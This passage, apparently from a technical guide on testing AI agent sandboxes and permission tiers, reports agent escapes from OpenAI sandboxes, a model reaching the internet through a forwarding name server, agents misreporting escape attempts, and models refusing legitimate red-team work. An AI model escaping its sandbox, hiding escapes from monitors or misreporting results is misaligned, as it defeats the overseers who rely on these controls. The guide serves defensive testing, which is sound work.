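The order to stop isn't enough, since a similar instruction soon lost its effect when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run. Supervision can also fail. On 20 September a model at OpenAI got limited internet access during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. A second sandbox limits the damage if either the instruction or the supervision fails.

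An agent working offline can't demonstrate an open connection by loading an outside page. Instead, the tester can put a canary server in the outer sandbox to stand in for the internet, and count any connection to it as an escape. This wouldn't show whether the live environment has a connection that shouldn't be there, which was the problem in Anthropic's July incidents. Detecting such a connection requires a scripted probe in the live environment.

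Monitoring can also interfere with the test. Anthropic now uses a classifier in its evaluations that recognises aggressive probing and escape attempts, blocks them before they run and ends the task. If a similar monitor blocks a tester agent's attempt, the attempt never reaches the sandbox's boundary. The tester should record that the monitor stopped the attempt, then repeat it in the outer sandbox with the monitor off.

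### OpenAI's agent-run testing

OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox used in its July evaluation, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), but agents got past it by combining flaws nobody knew about. That gave OpenAI a reason to test its sandboxes more often, and in its August technical report it planned to have its own models test its research environments regularly. The tests would cover software, supporting services and configuration together, because a route out may depend on several of them. OpenAI's existing security teams were running the first assessments, with the aim of moving to "continuous agentic red teaming". Red teaming means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does.

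OpenAI published the first large results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of agents had worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Diario TI. OpenAI gave them code, configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. A low-tier agent wouldn't normally have that much information, so a search like this should find more than the same agents would from inside an ordinary sandbox.

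According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing" their activity from OpenAI's monitors. That is a narrower result than finding no route. They did find previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and hidden channels between agents that should have been isolated. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software, tightened its network rules and told the vendors. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators haven't verified all the fixes.

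OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue this work. It also now includes intensive red teaming in its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead securely.

Simple probes are still necessary even after extensive searches. OpenAI had already hardened and red-teamed its research environments by late August, but the model that got out on 20 September used a name server that forwarded lookups to the internet. A script could probably have found the forwarding by looking up a random hostname under a domain the company owned, then checking whether the query reached that domain's name server.

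### Why an agent's failure can mislead

An agent may fail to reach a restricted service because it never tried. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-creator of Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT, describes agents that refused to build legitimate tests because the underlying model classified the goal as harmful. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that a leading American model refused to process the attacker's data when Hugging Face's staff were investigating July's break-in, so they used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. Released versions of Claude also run with classifiers that block some hacking work.

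If the agent refuses to test the boundary, the run provides no evidence about the sandbox, and the tester should leave it out of the count. A model that won't test the boundary might not attack it either, but as Anthropic points out, safeguards in a model affect only what an agent tends to do and don't limit what it is capable of.

An agent may also give up too soon. AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, added roughly the same amount to the success rate in SandboxEscapeBench. AISI stopped its runs at 2.5 million tokens. A company that stops at a tenth of that will see fewer escapes from the same sandbox.

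Some agents lack the skill to break out. SandboxEscapeBench has 18 scenarios, and in AISI's tests no model solved the hardest ones, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Smaller models did much worse as the scenarios became more complex. Every successful breakout used a previously disclosed flaw, but four months later, in July, OpenAI's agents were finding and combining undisclosed ones. A pass with the models available in March would therefore have been weak evidence about the models available in July. The tester should record the model, its token budget and its instructions with each result, and repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available.

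Finally, the agent may misreport what happened. In *Sandbox Breakout Probe Report*, gilesknap (2026), the developer of claude-sandbox, had 20 agents make ten attempts each to break out. The agents first marked 24 attempts as inconclusive, but after a second run of those, the final count was 200 blocked. When gilesknap repeated the exercise with a higher reasoning setting, the agents first reported two escapes, but independent re-runs changed both results to blocked.

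Those mistakes were easy to catch because a reported escape gets attention. An agent that escaped but reported failure would be more dangerous, and a tester who read only its summary would miss the escape. As in SandboxBench's breakout challenges, the tester should check a marker from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter the result.

### How low the success rate could be

A run is silent if the agent made a real attempt and an outside check confirms that it didn't reach the restricted resource. If the agent succeeds with probability r in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all silent is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>.

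The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If the true rate were above the bound, n silent runs would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Silent runs | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
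| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Five silent runs are therefore compatible with an agent that escapes almost half the time. Even 300 may not be enough if the company plans to run many agents, because the escape rate could still be 1%, which would produce ten escapes on average in 1,000 runs. To lower the bound to one expected escape in 1,000 runs, the tester would need about 3,000 silent runs.

Finding a rare escape this way takes a great many runs. At the rate of harmful break-ins in Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Those models were not told to look for a gap in the environment, so a tester agent that is told to look should need far fewer runs.

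### How likely a hole still is

The upper bound describes how often the agent succeeds. A company may care more about whether the boundary has a hole at all. Judging that requires an estimate, made before the test, of the probability p that a hole exists. Let q be the probability that one run finds the hole if there is one.

If there is a hole, n independent runs are all silent with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. If there isn't, they are certain to be silent. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability of a hole after n silent runs is:

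p(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> / (p(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.2 and the tester makes five runs, none of which reports a hole. With q = 0.5, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.03125 = 0.00625, and dividing it by 0.00625 + 0.8 gives a 0.8% probability that a hole exists. With q = 0.1, the probability is 12.9%.

| Chance that one run finds the hole (q) | After 1 silent run | After 5 | After 20 | Runs needed to get below 1% |
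|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% | 31 |
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 320 |

An agent that always refuses has q = 0, and the probability stays at 20% however often the tester runs it. The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on q, which the tester can estimate by planting holes and measuring how often the agent finds them. Planted holes may be easier to find than real ones, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a lower q.

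The starting probability p is a judgement, since the published incidents don't show how common holes are. With q = 0.1, five silent runs lower a starting value of 5% to 3.0%, and one of 50% to 37.1%. If a company's engineers disagree that much about p, five runs with a weak agent won't bring them to agreement.

### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume independent runs, but runs of the same agent share a model and often the same instructions and token budget. If the model lacks knowledge of a type of flaw, every run may miss it.

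Suppose p is again 0.2, but the tester doesn't know whether the agent has the skill to find the hole. There is an even chance that each run would find it with probability 0.5, and an even chance that no run ever would. The average is 0.25, and a tester who put that average into the formula would be far too confident:

| Silent runs | Probability of a hole if every run has an independent 0.25 chance | Probability of a hole if the agent may lack the skill |
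|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 11.1% |

In the last column, the first few runs nearly rule out any hole the agent could find. More runs hardly help, because the remaining 11.1% comes from holes it can't find.

If the 200 blocked attempts on claude-sandbox had been independent, they would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate. But each agent made ten of them, and the agents worked on the same sandbox and presumably shared a model. If each agent's ten attempts could only succeed or fail together, there would effectively be 20 results, and the bound would be 13.9%. The attempts also differed by design, so there was no single success rate for the formula to bound.

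A fault in the test environment can affect every run too. If the canary is missing or the sandbox lacks a program the agent needs, 300 runs will produce no alert for the same reason. Agents may also influence one another through a shared service, as OpenAI's did when they left files in the package service. If one agent leaves a note that a route doesn't work, all the others could decide not to try it. The tester should give each run a fresh sandbox and check the positive controls throughout the series.

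Ten varied runs will usually give the tester more information than ten copies of one run. The tester can use models from different developers, change the instructions and the token budget, and let some agents read the configuration while others start with only what an agent in that tier can see. The runs still won't be fully independent, because different models learn from much of the same public material.

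A fixed script is the extreme case. Suppose p, the probability of a hole before testing, is 0.2 and the script's list covers 60% of the holes that might exist. If its positive controls work, one run finds any hole on the list, so a run that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hole to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.8), or 9.1%. A thousand more such runs on an unchanged system leave it at 9.1%, because every run checks the same list. To lower it further, the tester has to add probes for other routes or use an agent that might find them.

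## When to run the tests and what to do when one fails

Agent systems change often, and a change can invalidate an earlier pass. For example, an administrator might add a host to an allowlist, or a new sandbox might start without its firewall rules. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which probes to run before each agent starts, which changes should trigger the rest, and who stops the agents if a probe reaches a restricted service.

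### Checks before the agent starts

A pre-flight check is a short set of probes that run in the agent's environment before the agent does. Davidovich and colleagues built one into Boundary-Bench, a tool they released in August 2026 to measure how well coding agents work under security restrictions. It has three nested levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Control | Work as an administrator, with no limits on files or network |
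| Non-root | Work as an ordinary user, with files and network still open |
| NIST-derived high | Work as an ordinary user, connect only to 205 listed domains and the model provider, and write only in a few working folders |

The check runs once in each sandbox and tests every restriction. Direct probes attempt the forbidden operation. Adversarial probes attempt it in a less obvious way, such as from a nested shell or through an unusual port. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work.

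If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt as an infrastructure error and starts again in a fresh sandbox. The agent hasn't run yet, so the failure can't count against its score. The check also deletes its working files and confirms they are gone. Other testers should delete theirs too, because a leftover script would show the agent which routes the tester had thought of, and a leftover control credential would let it use one.

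Replacing the sandbox is safer than repeating a failed probe until it passes. Suppose a faulty firewall rule lets a probe through half the time. Five attempts would produce at least one refusal 97% of the time, and a script that accepted any refusal would then start the agent behind the faulty firewall. A replacement sandbox has the same problem if it uses the same firewall, so the company should count the sandboxes it discards. One failure in thousands of starts may be a glitch, but if the same probe fails in several sandboxes, the fault is probably in something they share.

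Alibaba uses a similar check in *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), where agents rebuild an application by operating a running copy of it. An agent could cheat by reading the original source code. Before each run, a probe uses the agent's identity or access token to confirm that the protected files are unreadable and the workspace is writable. If the probe fails, Alibaba treats the run as an infrastructure failure and gives the model no score.

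On Windows, the check also confirms that the agent can reach its model. If there is an outside address available that would normally respond, the check confirms that the agent can't reach it directly. After the run, the software restores the machine's previous firewall settings and verifies them. If the restoration fails, the run is void.

The Android version doesn't verify a network filter, and Alibaba acknowledges that its other measures there "do not establish hard network isolation". An Android run could therefore pass its pre-flight check with an open connection. One Ubuntu run had a smaller gap, where the agent couldn't read the application's files but could see from the list of running processes which software toolkit the application used. This didn't help much, since the agent's version passed only 3.6% of the programmatic tests.

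Alibaba's runs can last 20 hours, and a check at the start can't detect a control that fails hours later. For long runs, a company can repeat the probes at intervals and once more before it destroys the sandbox. If the last probe finds a failure, it is too late to protect anything, but the company will know which run to investigate. Probes in the middle of a run have to clean up especially carefully, because the agent can read anything they leave behind.

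### Checks that rely on the operator

Hawk has no escape probe yet, so its users have to check the sandbox's final settings themselves. METR tells them to look for an asterisk or the word "world", either of which can give the sandbox access to the whole internet. The word can appear in a different field from the list of domains, so a user who reads only that list could miss it.

The operator's defaults and the evaluation set can override the task's own file, so the final settings matter more than that file. METR warns, for example, against assuming that a sandbox uses gVisor without checking. A user could also add a basic probe to the task's setup that tries one forbidden and one permitted address from the agent's account, and stops the run if it reaches the forbidden address or fails to reach the permitted one.

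Anthropic asks outside organisations to verify the configuration before every evaluation when they test its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. A probe is a good way to check the configuration, particularly when two companies share an environment.

In August, OpenAI said it was adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. They complement OpenAI's agent-run testing and can catch a control that fails after an agent has started.

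### Changes that call for a retest

A pre-flight check has to be quick, so it can't cover the whole access matrix. The company can run the remaining tests when something relevant changes. AWS starts a test run whenever somebody changes an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. These tests examine the agent's behaviour, but the same trigger would work for access tests.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
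|---|---|---|
| A new connector, which links agents to another service | Agents may reach new data, perhaps through the connector's own credential | The new matrix cells, and canary records requested through the connector |
| A rotated credential | The new one may permit more, and the old one may still work | Both credentials against the restricted resources |
| A changed allowlist | More hosts may be within reach | The new host, an unlisted host and an unlisted subdomain, from every tier that uses the list |
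| A new model | The agent may be more skilled or have new tools that run at the provider | The agent-run tests and the provider's tools |
| A change of tier | The agent may keep its old access | Everything it held before the change |

Rotating a credential can also break the tests, because services will refuse every probe if the suite keeps using the old token. The suite should load the tier's current token at the start of each run, and a separate probe should confirm that services reject the old one.

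Changing the model doesn't alter the firewall, so the results of scripted probes should still hold if nothing else has changed. But other things often change with the model. For example, Boundary-Bench adds the model provider's address to the allowlist, so switching providers also changes the network rules.

The model named in the settings may not be the one that answers every request. When Davidovich and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests, because Anthropic by default sends requests flagged by its safety classifiers to that model. A record of an agent-run test should therefore include any fallback model.

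### What an agent keeps after a demotion

AWS's gateway applies a demotion to the agent's next call, but an agent may also have access that doesn't pass through the gateway. In the worked example, demoting an operator to builder changes five cells from allow to deny: reading and writing production, and connecting to, reading and writing the customer records. The tester should try those five operations using all the access the agent could have kept.

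| What the agent may have kept | Why it may still work | Probe after the demotion |
|---|---|---|
| An access token | Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time | Read a production canary |
| A refresh token, which obtains new access tokens | Revoking an access token may leave it valid | Request a new access token |
| An open database connection | The database may check the login only when the connection opens | Send another query on the same connection |
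| A signed download link | Anyone who has the link can use it | Open the link |
| A background job | It may still run under the operator's account | Check whether it can still change a canary |
| A task it gave to another agent | The other agent is still an operator | Check whether that agent can finish the task with operator permissions |

AWS gives a delegated action the lowest permission tier of any agent in the chain. If a builder agent passes a task to a higher-tier operator agent, the operator can use only the builder's permissions for that task.

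A test of whether demotion cancels access needs to run before the old token expires. Suppose access tokens last an hour, and an operator gets one at 11:50 and is demoted to builder at 12:00. If the customer-records service checks only the signature and expiry time, the token will work until 12:50, however quickly the gateway reacts. A probe at 12:05 would reveal the problem. By 13:00 the service would refuse the probe because the token had expired, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the demotion had cancelled it.

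The tester should get a new token just before the demotion, confirm that it works, and try it again right after the demotion. Another operator can send the same request as a positive control. The company also has to decide how long a token may keep working after a demotion. If the limit is one minute, hour-long tokens need a service that checks for revocation. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the delay without such a check.

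To test whether an open session still works after the agent is demoted, the tester has to connect before the demotion and keep the connection open. A new connection tests only whether the agent can log in again, and that login may fail while the old session still returns customer records.

Revoking access doesn't remove data that the agent has already copied. A tester can check for this by having the operator read a canary phrase before the demotion and searching the agent's files and saved memory for it afterwards. The safest remedy is to give the demoted agent a fresh sandbox and an empty memory. Destroying the old sandbox also ends its connections and local processes, but jobs the agent started elsewhere can keep running, and tokens still need revoking.

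### Fixed intervals in the payment-card standard

Companies that handle payment cards already have to test network boundaries on a schedule. Many use segmentation, which separates the network that holds card data from their other networks. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires penetration tests of that separation after any change to it and at least every 12 months, or every six months for service providers. Providers that host many customers must also test the separation between customers every six months, according to the standard's wording in WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*.

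These rules come from version 4.0.1, which was still current when the PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on it in *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The six-month limit applies to the gap between tests, according to the council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), so a provider that tested in January and September would break the rule.

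Six months between tests is too long for agents. If a hole opens at a random time and the next scheduled test always finds it, the hole stays open for half the interval on average. That is six months with annual tests, three months with six-monthly tests and 12 hours with daily tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 82 days after their first known file appeared on the package service, so both events could have happened between two six-monthly tests. At its reported rate, Amazon's sandbox service would create about 80 million sandboxes between annual tests.

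The council recommends testing service providers' segmentation as often as possible, partly because their networks are complex and change frequently. The same is often true of agent systems. A sensible schedule for most companies would be a pre-flight check in every sandbox, with the full matrix run once a day and after the events above. Slower searches for indirect routes could run weekly or monthly.

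Scheduled tests are useful even if a company retests after every known change, because somebody may make a change without reporting it. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that internal penetration tests can reveal unreported changes by finding systems that the company didn't know about. The council also requires the tester to be organisationally independent. Its *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025) gives the example that a network administrator shouldn't be responsible for scanning the network. Similarly, the team that runs a tier shouldn't be the only one to test it.

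### Responding to a failed test

The same questionnaire lists segmentation and automated security testing tools among the critical controls whose failures a company must detect and address promptly, so a test suite that silently stops running would also count as a failure. After a failure, the company must restore the control, record the cause and duration, deal with any security problems that arose in the meantime, prevent a recurrence and resume monitoring.

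The company should first stop the whole affected tier of agents, because an agent could use the hole while people are still looking for its cause. In the worked example, every operator shares the firewall rule that exposed the finance server's login page, so stopping only the sandbox that ran the probe would leave the other operators with access to the page. The tester should run the finance canary probes after the operators have stopped and before the administrator closes the firewall.

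AWS's scheme has an emergency stop, a single policy that makes the gateway deny all tool calls, typically within seconds. An agent with a shell and a token that works outside the gateway could keep acting, so the company also needs a way to freeze the sandboxes. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. Staff should freeze a sandbox before deleting anything, since its files may be the only record of what the agent did. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage.

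Somebody must have the authority to do this at any hour. OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after June's alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively identify a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule covers alerts from systems that monitor models' reasoning and actions, and a company could apply it to failed isolation tests too. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

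A pause is disruptive, particularly for operators that look after live systems, so people may be tempted to dismiss a failure as a false alarm. In Anthropic's reviews of training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A canary phrase in the probe's output makes a failed access test much harder to dismiss.

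Next, the company should revoke every credential the tier held and any it could have obtained through the hole. In the example, these are the operators' tokens and any finance credentials an operator could have read. The company should then probe with each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

The log search should start from the last confirmed pass. Suppose the finance probe passed on 1 March and failed on 17 March, and the administrator remembers changing the rule on 10 March. The search should still start from 1 March, because the administrator may be wrong or somebody else may have opened another route. If the probe is new, the search has to start from the tier's creation or the oldest available log. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

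The company should check the firewall logs for connections from operators' sandboxes and the finance server's logs for login attempts. The tester's requests contain markers that will distinguish them from an agent's. If the logs are incomplete and show no use of the hole, the company should record that it doesn't know whether an agent used it.

PCI DSS requires another penetration test after a repair. Repeating only the failed probe may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents got out through another flaw soon after the company repaired its package service. In the finance example, the tester should repeat the full network suite for every tier behind that firewall. Somebody other than the administrator who fixed the rule should approve the restart.

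Finally, the tester should add a probe for this case to the regular suite, then reopen the hole in a test copy to confirm that the probe catches it. If the hole could reappear in a single sandbox, the pre-flight check also needs a version of the probe.

### The cost of strict limits

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times at each of Boundary-Bench's levels. Every agent did worse and cost more at the strictest level than with no restrictions. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agents at the extremes paid in different ways:

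| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

Seven tasks were impossible within the limits because six required the agent to write to protected system folders and one needed a file from a blocked website. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. It fell 5.6 points when the agents lost their administrator rights and another 1.8 points under the strictest level's additional limits, which included the allowlist and read-only folders.

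The agents seldom gave up early, and more of them ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents working around the blocked step, for example by compiling a tool from source because they couldn't install it normally.

Failed jobs and higher bills create pressure to widen access, because a team can't see the incidents that the limits prevented. Boundary-Bench measures these drawbacks but doesn't estimate how much the limits improve security. Its numbers come from one benchmark with three runs per task at each level, so they are a poor guide to how large the drawbacks would be in any particular company.

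Approving each requested domain can open far more access than the work needs. The benchmark's published solutions used 30 internet domains, 21 of which weren't on the allowlist. A company that approved each domain on request would have added all 21. But the network block alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent files for the others from permitted domains. For example, Davidovich and colleagues found that a permitted Amazon address had identical copies of a model hosted by Hugging Face. Testing by hostname can miss this, because a probe of Hugging Face's address would be blocked even though the same files were available elsewhere.

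Some task failures that appear to come from an agent's permission limits have other causes. In one task, no agent succeeded under the strictest limits because the grading program looked for the finished software only in the usual system location. After Davidovich and colleagues made the program check the agents' workspace too, the success rate rose to 80.6%. A company should rule out this kind of problem before it changes a permission.

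The company can also predict which jobs the limits will affect most by replaying previously successful solutions under those limits. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked under the limits, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. For jobs like those, the company could install the necessary tools in advance or allow more time.

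Some jobs need more access. Davidovich and colleagues left the seven impossible tasks as failures because they refused to make exceptions for individual tasks, but a company may need the work done. It can move the job to a tier that already has the access, or have a trusted process fetch the one file the agent needs. Adding the host to the tier's allowlist would open the host to every agent in the tier. If the company does that temporarily, it should set an end date and schedule a probe for the day after to confirm that the host is blocked again.
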